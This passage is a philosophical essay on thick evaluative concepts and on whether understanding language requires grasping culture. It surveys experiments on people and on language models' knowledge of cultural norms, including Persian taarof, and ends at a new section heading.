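The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that surgeons caused great pain before there were anesthetics, but were not normally being cruel. Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, add that a falling rock would also be cruel on this definition. They suggest including the motive:

*An act is cruel if it causes great suffering and the agent either wants the suffering for its own sake or is indifferent to it.*

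This definition excludes rocks, and surgeons who regretted the pain. But Putnam also describes a case in which someone debauches a young person to keep her from fulfilling a great talent. She may never feel obvious pain, yet the act may be extremely cruel. Elstein and Hurka handle this case by replacing "great suffering" with "some evil", since wasting a great talent is an evil or at least the loss of a great good. Their new definition fits the case but is no longer purely descriptive, because "evil" is an evaluation.

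To avoid the evaluation, one could list the evils instead:

*An act is cruel if it causes great suffering or the loss of a talent, and the agent wants this result for its own sake or is indifferent to it.*

Now suppose a dying man's estranged daughter phones to forgive him, and a nurse who dislikes him never passes on the message. He had not expected a call, so he suffers no more than before, and he loses no talent. Most people would still call the nurse cruel. We could add frustrating someone's deepest wishes to the list, but then a woman would also be cruel if she turned down a stranger obsessed with marrying her and gave no thought to how he took it. The difference seems to be that the nurse owed her patient the message, while the woman owed the stranger nothing. A definition of cruelty that depends on what people owe each other is again evaluative.

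The condition about indifference has the same problem. A farmer who gives his hens slightly larger cages is not wholly indifferent to their pain. Whether he cares enough not to count as cruel depends on how much their pain matters.

Other thick concepts are similarly hard to define. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* starts from the idea that courage is strength and determination in the face of conflict. He imagines a man in a hospital who wants to read in peace and slaps every crying baby in the room. The man is determined, but he isn't courageous. One could add that a courageous act must not be too foolish or hurtful, but deciding what counts as too foolish or hurtful requires an evaluation.

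A few failed definitions do not prove that no definition could succeed. People used the word "water" for thousands of years before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and cruel acts might likewise share a neutral feature that nobody has found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that McDowell's argument has to exclude this possibility too. The cases above can't exclude it, but they do show that ordinary speakers don't rely on such a feature, because speakers can classify the nurse at once without being able to say what neutral feature she shares with someone who kicks a dog.

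### Hare's cynic and Blackburn's loaded words

R. M. Hare was one of the non-cognitivists McDowell had in mind. He thought the descriptive meaning of a thick word is more firmly attached to it than the evaluative meaning. If admirers of ruthless capitalism began to use "selfish" as praise, other people would still understand them, but if they began to use it for people who give their money away, others would think they had the wrong word.

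Hare answered McDowell's kind of argument with an example that Blomberg quotes. A hard-bitten man recognizes the qualities that people call kind but does not esteem them. He then meets someone whose qualities are slightly different. Hare thought the man could easily predict that people who esteem the original qualities will probably esteem these too, and so call this person kind.

Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a separate descriptive sense, which is the point in dispute. Hare's example also supports the culture claim more than it weakens it. His cynic makes his prediction by asking what other people will esteem. Unlike McDowell's outsider, he knows their values well enough to apply them to someone new, though he does not share them.

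Simon Blackburn also separates description from attitude, but he does not tie each word to one fixed attitude. "Frugal" is usually praise, but it criticizes someone whose main job is to entertain guests. He suggests that such words may be only loaded, with an attitude that comes from how people use them. He also thinks that criticizing a way of speaking requires separating the two parts. When people call grown women "cute", he says, they are responding to an infantile, unthreatening appearance with admiration or envy. To object, a critic has to be able to identify the appearance and then ask whether it deserves that response.

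According to Blomberg, Blackburn can resist McDowell's conclusion even if the outsider fails. Blackburn rejects McDowell's assumption that non-cognitivists must tie every genuine moral concept to some natural kind of thing in the world. That may save non-cognitivism, but it doesn't help the outsider. If frugal acts have only people's attitude toward them in common, someone who wants to use "frugal" correctly has to know about that attitude.

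### Building thick concepts from thin ones

Elstein and Hurka defend the view that a thick concept combines description and thin evaluation, but they accept McDowell's premise that nobody can tell what an interesting thick word applies to without making evaluations. They argue that McDowell refuted only the crudest version of this view, on which the description alone determines what the word applies to and the evaluation merely adds approval or disapproval. They propose two better kinds of definition.

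In one kind of these words, the description specifies only the general type of feature that the evaluation is based on. Someone who calls a distribution of goods "just" is saying that it is good because of some feature of how the goods are divided, without saying which feature. An egalitarian thinks the feature is equality, while someone else may think it is reward according to merit. They share the concept of justice but disagree about which distributions are just. A listener has to know what each person thinks makes a distribution good to know how that person will use the word.

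"Selfish" can work the same way. Suppose a man chooses 10 units of happiness for himself over 11 for someone else. A strict impartialist will call this selfish. Someone who thinks people may favor themselves a little will disagree, but would call him selfish if he chose his 10 units over 1,000 for someone else.

The other kind of definition puts a second evaluation inside the description. On Elstein and Hurka's account, a courageous act is a good one in which the agent accepts harm or the risk of it for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilization was worth more than their lives. Someone who dies resisting a robber who wanted a nickel is foolhardy. Someone who didn't know what people consider worth dying for couldn't tell these cases apart.

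Some defenders of McDowell might answer that the thin judgments depend on the thick ones. On their view, we can't know whether a goal is good in the way that matters for courage until we have judged which acts are courageous. Elstein and Hurka find this implausible, because it would mean that someone could establish that a goal is good in the ways relevant to courage and benevolence and still have no idea whether it is good in the way relevant to integrity.

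This dispute affects how much a learner has to learn. If Elstein and Hurka are right, a learner who knew what a community considers good and bad, and how good or bad, could work out much of its thick vocabulary. If their opponents are right, she might have to learn the values behind each word separately. Philosophers who disagree about nearly everything else in this debate accept that she has to grasp the community's values either way.

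### Correct use without the attitude

Croom discusses an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagined a people called the Kumi. They use the word "gopa" for killing an outsider in the face of danger, and they glory in such acts. If that description were complete, a visitor could use "gopa" perfectly while finding every gopa act horrible and without knowing why the Kumi glory in them.

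But suppose the Kumi refuse to call a killing gopa if the killer was drunk or did it for money. The visitor could memorize these exceptions and still not know whether the word applied when a man killed an enemy by accident while running away. To decide, she would have to work out what the Kumi admire, perhaps daring on behalf of the group, though she could do this and remain as horrified as before.

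Croom makes the stronger claim that mastering a moral concept requires a moral upbringing, but his examples don't establish this. To see that the man who slaps babies isn't courageous, a person has to know that the community cares more about babies than about a quiet place to read. Growing up in the community is one way to learn this, but a visitor might learn it by asking questions.

People who leave a community often seem to keep its concepts after giving up its values. Williams thought that when members of a traditional society question its practices, they may lose their old concepts and the knowledge they had by using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that they might keep the concepts and drop the approval or disapproval. For example, a woman who has lost her faith can still tell which jokes her parents would find blasphemous, though she may now use the word only to report their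 opinion. Because she once held the values, her case doesn't show that someone could learn the word without ever holding them. A lifelong atheist who knows which jokes to avoid at a religious wedding is a better example of that.

### Is the evaluation part of the meaning?

Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, thinks that the overall evaluation is not part of what thick words mean. In his view, people who use a word like "lewd" nearly always disapprove of what they describe, and everyone knows this, so listeners take the disapproval for granted. He thinks the main point of calling a show lewd is to say what kind of show it was.

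His evidence comes mostly from words that some people object to. Someone who sees nothing especially good in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste," to say that Isolde isn't chaste, or even to ask whether she is. If the approval were an ordinary part of the word's meaning, it should disappear when a speaker denies that the word applies or merely asks whether it does, just as a person can ask whether a painting is beautiful without praising it.

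Speakers can also use these words without making the usual evaluation. The philosopher Matti Eklund imagines someone who enjoyed a carnival but complains that it wasn't lewd, and hopes it will be next year. The complaint makes sense, and the speaker clearly has nothing against lewdness.

In defense of the view that thick words evaluate as part of their meaning, Brent Kyle argues that a person who thinks restraint is never good in itself must conclude that nobody is chaste. That would explain why such a person avoids asking whether Isolde is chaste, since the question suggests that she might be. The explanation is clever but harder to apply to the carnival, because someone who wants more lewdness doesn't seem to think that nothing is lewd.

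If Väyrynen is right, thick words don't prove that anyone needs an evaluative concept to think about sexual restraint, and the argument from their literal meaning to values is weaker. But on his account, the evaluation depends on social facts, such as how people in a particular place use "chaste" and what they think of those it describes. Someone who didn't know these facts would miss much of what English speakers tell one another when they use the word. The culture claim is about understanding language as people do, so it can still be true even if the evaluation belongs entirely to pragmatics.

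McDowell's outsider would also still face most of his difficulties on Väyrynen's view. Väyrynen allows that an evaluation may be embedded in a word's meaning, as the value of a goal is in Elstein and Hurka's definition of "courageous". He also accepts that thick words rarely have neutral paraphrases, perhaps because what counts as rude or generous varies with context.

### Taking the evaluation back

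Philosophers had mostly relied on their own sense of which sentences sound wrong, but Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, asked other speakers. Their test uses the fact that people can take back something they only suggested without contradicting themselves, but not something they said. "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left some, but the speaker can add that she may have eaten them all. A speaker who calls Tom a bachelor can't add that he may be married.

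The researchers analyzed answers from 779 native English speakers. Each participant read several sentences in which a speaker said something and then took part of it back, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy." Participants rated whether the speaker had contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes).

| What the speaker took back | Average contradiction rating |
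|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that a word usually carries, such as "some" for "not all" | 3.04 |
| The praise in a positive thick word, applied to behavior | 5.98 |
| The criticism in a negative thick word, applied to behavior | 7.29 |
| Part of a word's literal meaning, such as that a couch is furniture | 7.33 |

Taking back the evaluation sounded much more like taking back part of the literal meaning than like taking back a suggestion. "Cruel" had the highest rating of the 12 thick words. It scored 8.05 when it described behavior, almost the same as "couch" (8.07) and well above "lake" (6.10), both in the literal-meaning group. Averaged together, positive and negative thick words scored slightly but reliably lower than the literal meanings.

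Nobody had predicted from theories of thick concepts that praise would be easier to take back than criticism. "Honest" had the lowest rating, 5.12 for behavior. Participants may have thought of people who are too honest, whereas it is hard to imagine someone who is cruel for good reasons. But the difference also appeared when the words described a person's character, and an honest character is rarely a bad thing. Willemsen and Reuter also suggest that people are less willing to let a speaker retract criticism because it can damage a reputation. If so, the ratings for negative words partly reflect disapproval of the speaker. In *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) propose that positive words have a second, neutral use, in which a speaker can convincingly say she means no praise.

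The results count against the theory that thick words merely suggest an evaluation in the way that "some" suggests "not all". They don't refute Väyrynen, who agrees that a speaker can't call someone chaste and then flatly deny meaning anything good by it. His evidence comes from less direct cases, such as the complaint about the carnival, and the experiment included none of these. The researchers also deliberately left out the words his argument relies on most, religious and sexual terms that some speakers find objectionable.

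The test shows that English speakers know "cruel" is a criticism, but not that they need this knowledge to recognize cruelty, so it does not directly address McDowell's premise. Researchers could test the premise by teaching volunteers an unfamiliar thick word from examples, explaining its point to only half of them, and asking everyone to classify new cases.

### Harming on purpose

Evaluation may also affect words that seem purely descriptive, such as "intentionally", which seems to describe only what was in a person's mind. The philosopher Joshua Knobe reported experimental evidence for this in a 2003 paper in the journal *Analysis*. He asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profits.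 The program goes ahead, and the environment suffers.

Most people (82%) said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm". The chairman again cared only about profits, but the environment benefited. Only 23% said he helped it intentionally. His state of mind seems the same in both stories, so the difference apparently came from what people thought of the result.

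The finding has held up well. Many Labs 2 (2018), a project in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 psychology experiments, found a difference at least as large as Knobe's. Other researchers have found it in Hindi speakers and in preschool children.

Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about what causes it. Knobe thinks that moral judgment is part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. Others think that people know what "intentionally" means but let their wish to blame the chairman distort their answers. The philosopher Edouard Machery found a similar pattern with no moral issue involved. In his story, a man wants the largest smoothie in the shop. When he learns that it now costs a dollar more and says he doesn't care, nearly everyone says that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When he learns instead that it comes in a free souvenir cup, fewer than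 half say that he got the cup intentionally. Machery concluded that people consider a drawback intentional when someone knowingly accepts it in return for a benefit, and that they see the harm to the environment this way.

Each of these explanations gives values some role. Even in Machery's explanation, a listener has to know that people count a dollar as a cost and a souvenir as a benefit. But if the effect is only a bias, someone without it could fully understand "intentionally". She would need to know about people's values only to predict when they will misapply the word. The experiment therefore supports the culture claim less directly than thick concepts do.

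### Poison, persons and side effects

A related argument appears on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The article *Value-laden* calls a category value-laden if nobody could reliably tell what belongs in it without knowing a lot about human goals and desires. Many of these categories, including "poison", do not look like moral ones. Whether vodka is a poison depends partly on how bad one thinks its effects are, and people who agree about what it does to the liver may disagree about how bad that is.

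Another example is a request to cure cancer without important side effects. Suppose one cure raises a thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, and another raises serotonin by 5% and noticeably changes the patient's moods. People would probably call only the second side effect important. A machine could predict both changes exactly and still not know this. People find the distinction obvious because they already have the values it depends on.

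Arbital argues that such categories are hard to learn from examples. A learner usually picks the simplest rule that fits its examples, and the boundary of a value-laden category is complicated when described in neutral terms. Suppose programmers teach a machine the category "person" by telling it that rocks, shoes and cats are not people and that Alice, Bob and Carol are. The machine then encounters a human brain frozen in the hope of reviving it later. By most physical measures the brain is more like a rock than like Alice, so a simple rule would probably classify it as a thing. A human who wanted to avoid killing anyone would be more careful, because she would ask why it matters whether something is a person.

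The machine is in much the same position as McDowell's outsider. The programmers have given it correct examples but not the point of the category, and it misclassifies new cases that depend on that point. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* explains why more examples may not help. If 18 things matter to a category and only 17 of them vary in the examples, the learner cannot discover the eighteenth.

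A commenter on the same page calls these arguments weak. The commenter says the complexity of human values only makes the problem "linearly harder", so that a learner needs more data in proportion to how much there is to learn. The commenter also doubts that understanding language means sorting things into naturally simple categories. A learner might instead collect many tentative and incomplete views about what is right, as people do, though some could be firm, such as a strong objection to violating autonomy.

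The reply is convincing about complexity, since natural languages are full of irregularities and children learn them by hearing a great many sentences. It is less convincing about the missing eighteenth factor, because the learner would need a different kind of data. A learner would find out nothing about that factor from a million more examples that leave it out.

In ordinary text, people usually do more than label things as cruel or poisonous. They give reasons, argue over borderline cases and invent strange ones, including frozen brains. Their choice of words also reflects their evaluations. In *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen used large collections of text to separate evaluative adjectives such as "courageous" from descriptive ones such as "narrow", and found that "truly" and "really" often draw attention to the evaluation. A learner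 that had never met anyone could use such clues to work out which words express approval or criticism.

Arbital says that no amount of intelligent study of biological data would teach a machine which substances people mean by "poison". That is true of biological data alone, but what people dread, forgive or refuse to drink is also a fact that a learner can study. Arbital partly concedes this, since it allows that a machine with a complete predictive model of a human being might be able to learn the boundaries of "right" from examples and by asking about unclear cases. Such a machine would succeed because it had learned what people value, so its success would be consistent with the claim that understanding language requires grasping human culture and values.

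## Tests of cultural understanding in people and language models

If understanding language requires grasping human culture and values, people who know a language but not its speakers' customs should misunderstand those speakers in predictable ways. Researchers have looked for such misunderstandings among people from different countries. More recently, they have tested language models, which learn about cultures from text without taking part in daily life.

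### Reading between the lines

In 1997 the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves published a questionnaire that measures how often people speak indirectly and how often they look for indirect meanings in what others say. Students in Seoul scored higher than American students on both. People with high scores understood certain indirect remarks more often and more quickly, so the questionnaire seems to measure more than people's opinions of themselves. Merkin's later questionnaire study, *Cross-cultural communication patterns*, also found Koreans less direct than Americans.

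The difference does not always appear. In *Choosing One's Words*, Berrios, Hu and Vaid (2025) gave Holtgraves's questionnaire to 56 native English speakers and 32 Koreans at a university in Texas and found no overall difference between the two groups. The Koreans had spent an average of 4.4 years in the United States, so they may have picked up American habits. The groups were also small enough that the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

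A questionnaire also can't show whether people who look for hidden meanings find the right ones. Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Conversing Across Cultures* with a note from an earlier experiment, in which an American had to write to a partner about the partner's poor ratings. The ratings averaged 3.14 on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 9 (very good). The American named three strengths, added that some other areas were poor but hard to evaluate, and ended with "Good job!" The researchers gave the note to 161 business students in the United States, China and South Korea, each in their own language, and asked them to reconstruct the ratings.

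All three groups were far too generous, with average guesses from 5.86 to 6.44, above the middle of the scale. Americans did worse when they thought the note came from a workplace (6.24) than when they thought it was about a friend's personality test (5.86). The setting made no reliable difference for the Chinese and Koreans. Americans and East Asians did not differ reliably in either setting, even though an American had written the note. Most of the misunderstanding seems to have come from the writer's tact rather than from cultural distance.

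In the same team's later questionnaires, Americans paid less attention to indirect meanings at work than outside it, while East Asians did not, so the gap between the groups was wider at work. Sanchez-Burks and colleagues trace this to an old Protestant belief that concern for people's feelings is out of place on the job. If they are right, a Korean engineer needs to know something about American values as well as English to tell whether her American manager's blunt comment was an insult.

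### Ways to fix a misunderstanding

Cultural ignorance does less damage if people can notice a misunderstanding and correct it. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examines how people do this in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, a language of Ghana. The researchers searched 48.5 hours of informal conversation between relatives and friends for moments when a listener signaled a problem and the speaker fixed it. They found 2,053, or about one every 1.4 minutes.

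Listeners in all 12 languages used the same three methods. They could signal a problem without saying what it was ("Huh?"), ask about one part of the remark ("Who?"), or offer a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). These accounted for 92% of cases on average. In every language, listeners also tended to choose the most specific method they could, which saves the speaker effort. The estimated chance that a listener would use the "Huh?" type was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when noise had drowned out the remark. *Is "Huh?" a Universal Word?* lists interjections from 31 languages that serve the same purpose as "Huh?", and most are a short syllable much like the English one.

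These findings count against the idea that conversation works by different rules in each culture. A traveler can rely on her hosts to recognize a puzzled look or a "Who?" and respond helpfully. But the people in the recordings knew one another well, so the study does not show how often repair succeeds between strangers from different cultures. Repair also depends on someone noticing the problem. A guest who mistakes a ritual invitation for a real one has no reason to say "Huh?" because nothing seems unclear.

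### The octopus on the cable

Whatever their customs, travelers and hosts have both seen rain and eaten meals. A language model trained only on text has done neither. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that such a system cannot learn meaning at all, however much text it gets. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to do:

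M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, so M consists of pairs (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an utterance means working out i from e. A listener starts with the conventional meaning of the words and adds what she knows about the situation and the speaker. For instance, to understand that a photographer asked someone to "do a Napoleon", she has to think of a hand tucked inside a coat. Intents are mostly about things outside language, such as windows and coats. Bender and Koller conclude that someone who sees only expressions cannot learn which intents go with them.

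Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It does well at small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in similar exchanges. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what she needs. GPT-2, a language model of the time, answered "You're not going to get away with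 this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, such as a request for help fending off a bear with sticks. GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test in 2025 doesn't clearly refute them, because it was also trained on pictures and people's judgments of its answers, and they allow that a system could learn some meaning from such additional data. Their concession about computer code does more damage to their argument. They argue that a model that sees only programs cannot learn what the programs do. But public code includes tests that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and they accept that a learner could get meaning from these tests if its developers had given it the ability to recognize them. It is hard to see why developers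 would need to add this ability, since predicting the next characters of a test already means predicting the output. Ordinary text contains similar evidence, such as stories about bears that report what people did with sticks and what happened as a result.

Some critics question the link between meaning and contact with the world. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The tracks mean nothing, but when a student named Luke texts the same sentence after reading it in a bad article, his message is about Peano. It is about him even though it is false (Gödel proved it), Luke has never met Peano, and Luke's only real belief about him is wrong. The name refers to Peano because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Text from the internet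 has the same kind of history, so a language model's words may refer to things in the world even if the model has no access to them.

Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that a language model's words refer, since a model may not belong to a community of speakers in the relevant way. Their argument is also weaker evidence than it may seem against the claim that understanding language requires grasping culture, because people can refer to things they know very little about. Luke can talk about Peano without being able to tell him from Gödel. In the same way, a model's word "rude" might refer to rudeness even if the model could not tell a rude remark from a polite one.

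Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, imagines a pure thinker, a being that has never had any senses or mental images. It could still think that one plus one is two, or that something causes its thoughts. If it could also read and write, it could learn about Barack Obama from sentences about him, as most people have. It would not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", though it could use the words knowledgeably. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses limits what a language model could understand but does not rule out understanding. He leaves open whether any existing model understands anything. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) likewise treats understanding as several things. It grants that acting in the world takes motor skills, but holds that text is enough for knowledge of structure.

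The word "painful" matters to the claim that understanding language requires grasping human culture and values, because concepts such as cruelty depend on the concept of pain. A reader who had never felt pain could still learn that people try to avoid it and that they forgive surgeons but not bullies for causing it. That might be enough to apply "cruel" correctly, unless Haugeland is right that a reader must have something at stake to understand.

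Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk, reasoning that casual messages serve mainly a social purpose and need little connection to the world. Tests of etiquette suggest that small talk is harder than they assumed.

### The taxi driver's offer

At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may tell his passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would recognize the offer as taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, and insist on paying. Taarof also calls for turning down a cup of tea before accepting it, playing down compliments, and repeating an invitation after a refusal.

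*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 450 such scenarios, which five native speakers reviewed. Each scenario sets a place, two roles and an opening remark, and the language model replies in its role. In about 70% of them, Persian custom calls for taarof. In the rest, taarof would be a mistake. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, a ritual refusal could seem disrespectful. A model that refused everything would therefore do badly. Another model, GPT-4, judged whether each reply met the expected norm and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50.

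The team tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, who grew up with Persian as a family language, usually outside Iran.

| Who replied | Correct when custom calls for taarof | Correct when it does not |
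|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models, prompted in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. An automatic politeness rater rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% fit Persian custom. Non-Iranian participants made similar mistakes. One declined chocolate several times, and when the host said "I won't take no for an answer," the participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!"

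Some of the replies were correct for the wrong reasons. GPT-4o, playing a friend at a restaurant, rightly insisted on paying a woman's bill, but explained that the man customarily pays, although the norm in that scenario applies to friends of either sex. A model that follows the wrong rule will make mistakes when the right rule requires a different reply, as the pupil in Wittgenstein's lesson did after 1000. GPT-4o was in fact right 43.6% of the time when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man.

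The models had more relevant information than their English replies showed. When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o's score rose by 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku's by 25, Llama 3's by 13 and Dorna's by 11. Removing the mention of Iran from the English version made almost no difference to the three larger models' scores. Persian text presumably contains many examples of taarof, so a model replying in Persian is likely to follow Persian etiquette. This fits the view that anyone who learns a language from its speakers also learns a good deal of their etiquette.

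Examples and further training also improved Llama 3's replies. The researchers held back 105 scenarios for testing, and Llama 3 initially scored 37.2% on those that call for taarof. With 12 worked examples in its prompt, it scored 57.6%. Training on appropriate replies raised its score to 59.0%, and training on pairs of better and worse replies raised it to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' 81.8%. The 79.5% may overstate Llama 3's ability, because GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the results, so Llama 3 may partly have learned to produce replies that GPT-4 rates highly. The test scenarios also came from the same collection as the training ones, and each allowed only a single reply, whereas real taarof goes back and forth.

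These scores measure how well a model responds when it takes the role of a person. *Cultural Compass* (2026) separates norms that apply only between people, such as dining etiquette, from norms for conversations between people and AI systems. A user might still ask a chatbot what to say to a taxi driver who offers a free ride, even though the chatbot would never receive that offer itself.

### Everyday norms in 90 societies

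Researchers can also ask a model for facts about a culture instead of putting it into a conversation. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate it is to do 15 everyday things, such as flirting, talking or reading a newspaper, in 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for all 150 combinations.

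The models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was 43% (GPT-5.4) to 49% (GPT-5) of the spread in the survey. They also did poorly at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behavior. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, the correlation between their estimates and the survey, averaged over the 150 combinations, ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Putting the questions in local languages raised the correlation by only 0.04 to 0.12. None of the models captured the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even in Arabic.

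They did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in attitudes toward vulgar behavior. A travel guide warns visitors not to kiss in public, but few people write down how their neighbors feel about someone reading a newspaper in company. This supports the worry of the AI critics discussed earlier that people leave much of their common sense out of what they write.

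But few people could say how acceptable 150 behaviors are in 90 societies, and those who couldn't would still understand their own language. Language models look much stronger when estimating norms within a single society. Eriksson and colleagues cite research in which models estimated everyday American norms more accurately than most American participants did.

Models have also done better with broad values than with everyday norms. For decades, the World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about subjects such as religion, authority and tolerance. Researchers use ten of its questions to place countries on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models to estimate how the people of 40 countries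 would answer these questions. On average, Gemini 3.6 Flash placed a country 0.15 units from its latest surveyed position, Claude Opus 4.8 0.18, GPT-5.5 0.19 and Qwen3.6-Plus 0.24. These placements are fairly accurate, since the average country lies 0.40 units from the center of the map. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

The models were worse at tracking change. They placed many countries closest to their positions in an earlier round of the survey, and the average lag ranged from 4.5 years for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 7.0 years for Claude Opus 4.8. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of the movement. Six other countries had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal in 4 of 24 cases.

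The contrast between the two studies may come from how much has been written about each subject. Scholars and journalists have written about the World Values Survey and its map for years, so a model can learn from text that Swedes are secular. It has to infer what Swedes think of laughing at a funeral from much less evidence.

### Knowing, applying and leaning

A model can correctly state a fact about a culture and still not apply it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B could identify cultural taboos and whether they respected them in practice. In more than 48% of cases, they identified the taboo when asked but did not respect it in practice. Both are small models, and larger ones may do better. Still, the result shows why a quiz about customs can't replace a test like the one on taarof.

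Value surveys can also measure which culture's answers a model tends to give when the prompt doesn't name one. Early studies, as Daryani and colleagues summarize them, found that models leaned toward the opinions of the United States and of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In 2026, Eriksson and colleagues compared the ratings four models gave when no society was named with the ratings they gave for specific societies. Each model's default ratings were closest, or in one case second closest, to its own ratings for the United States, but they were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey.

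A model whose answers lean toward one culture can still know how people in other cultures would answer. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They took a model's answer in English, with no country named, as its default. They then changed the prompt in one of four ways: they asked in the local language of a particular country, said that the user came from that country, told the model to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. For each change, they measured how much closer the model's answer moved to those of people in that country. A negative number means that the answer moved further away.

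| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as a person from there | Predict that person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

For three of the four models, asking for a prediction worked best. GPT-5.4 evidently had information about what Jordanians or Indians think that did not appear in its default answers and appeared only partly in its role-play, so judging it by its default answers would have underestimated its knowledge of Jordan.

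The improvements look small compared with the models' starting distances, which ranged from 0.31 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that distance was unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a whole population. If 62% of Jordanians agree with a statement and 38% disagree, even the best single answer doesn't match the 38% who disagree. Daryani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the percentages.

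### Fluent but foreign

All the models in these tests write fluent English, and many of them fail where a native of the culture would succeed. This combination does not refute the claim that understanding language requires grasping culture, because all the models have some grasp of culture. The five that struggled with taarof did well when directness was appropriate. They resemble an educated foreigner who has good manners but does not know the ones expected in Tehran.

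Their failures are also failures to understand. The passenger who thanks the driver and walks away knows every word of "Be my guest this time" but has misunderstood him, because the driver expects his fare. The claim that understanding language requires grasping culture predicts this kind of mistake.

The human scores show that the claim has to allow for degrees. Heritage speakers got 40% of the taarof scenarios wrong, and it would be odd to say that they don't understand Persian. Even native speakers got 18% wrong. Someone can understand a language well without fully grasping its speakers' customs, and there is no obvious minimum they must grasp to count as understanding it.

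The gains from Persian prompts and extra training bear on how a learner can acquire that grasp. Llama 3 had never ridden in a taxi or felt embarrassed about accepting an offer too quickly, yet a few hundred training examples brought it most of the way to native performance on the test. This counts against the view that a learner can pick up norms like taarof only by taking part in Iranian life. It is still consistent with the claim that understanding language requires grasping culture, because Llama 3 got better at understanding Iranians by learning their norms.

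More text will not close every gap, because a model can't learn from text what nobody has written down. Surveys can supply some of what is missing. The survey that Eriksson and colleagues used recorded how people in 90 societies feel about newspapers, and later models may do better on it simply because their training data includes the results.

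## Knowing a culture's values and holding them

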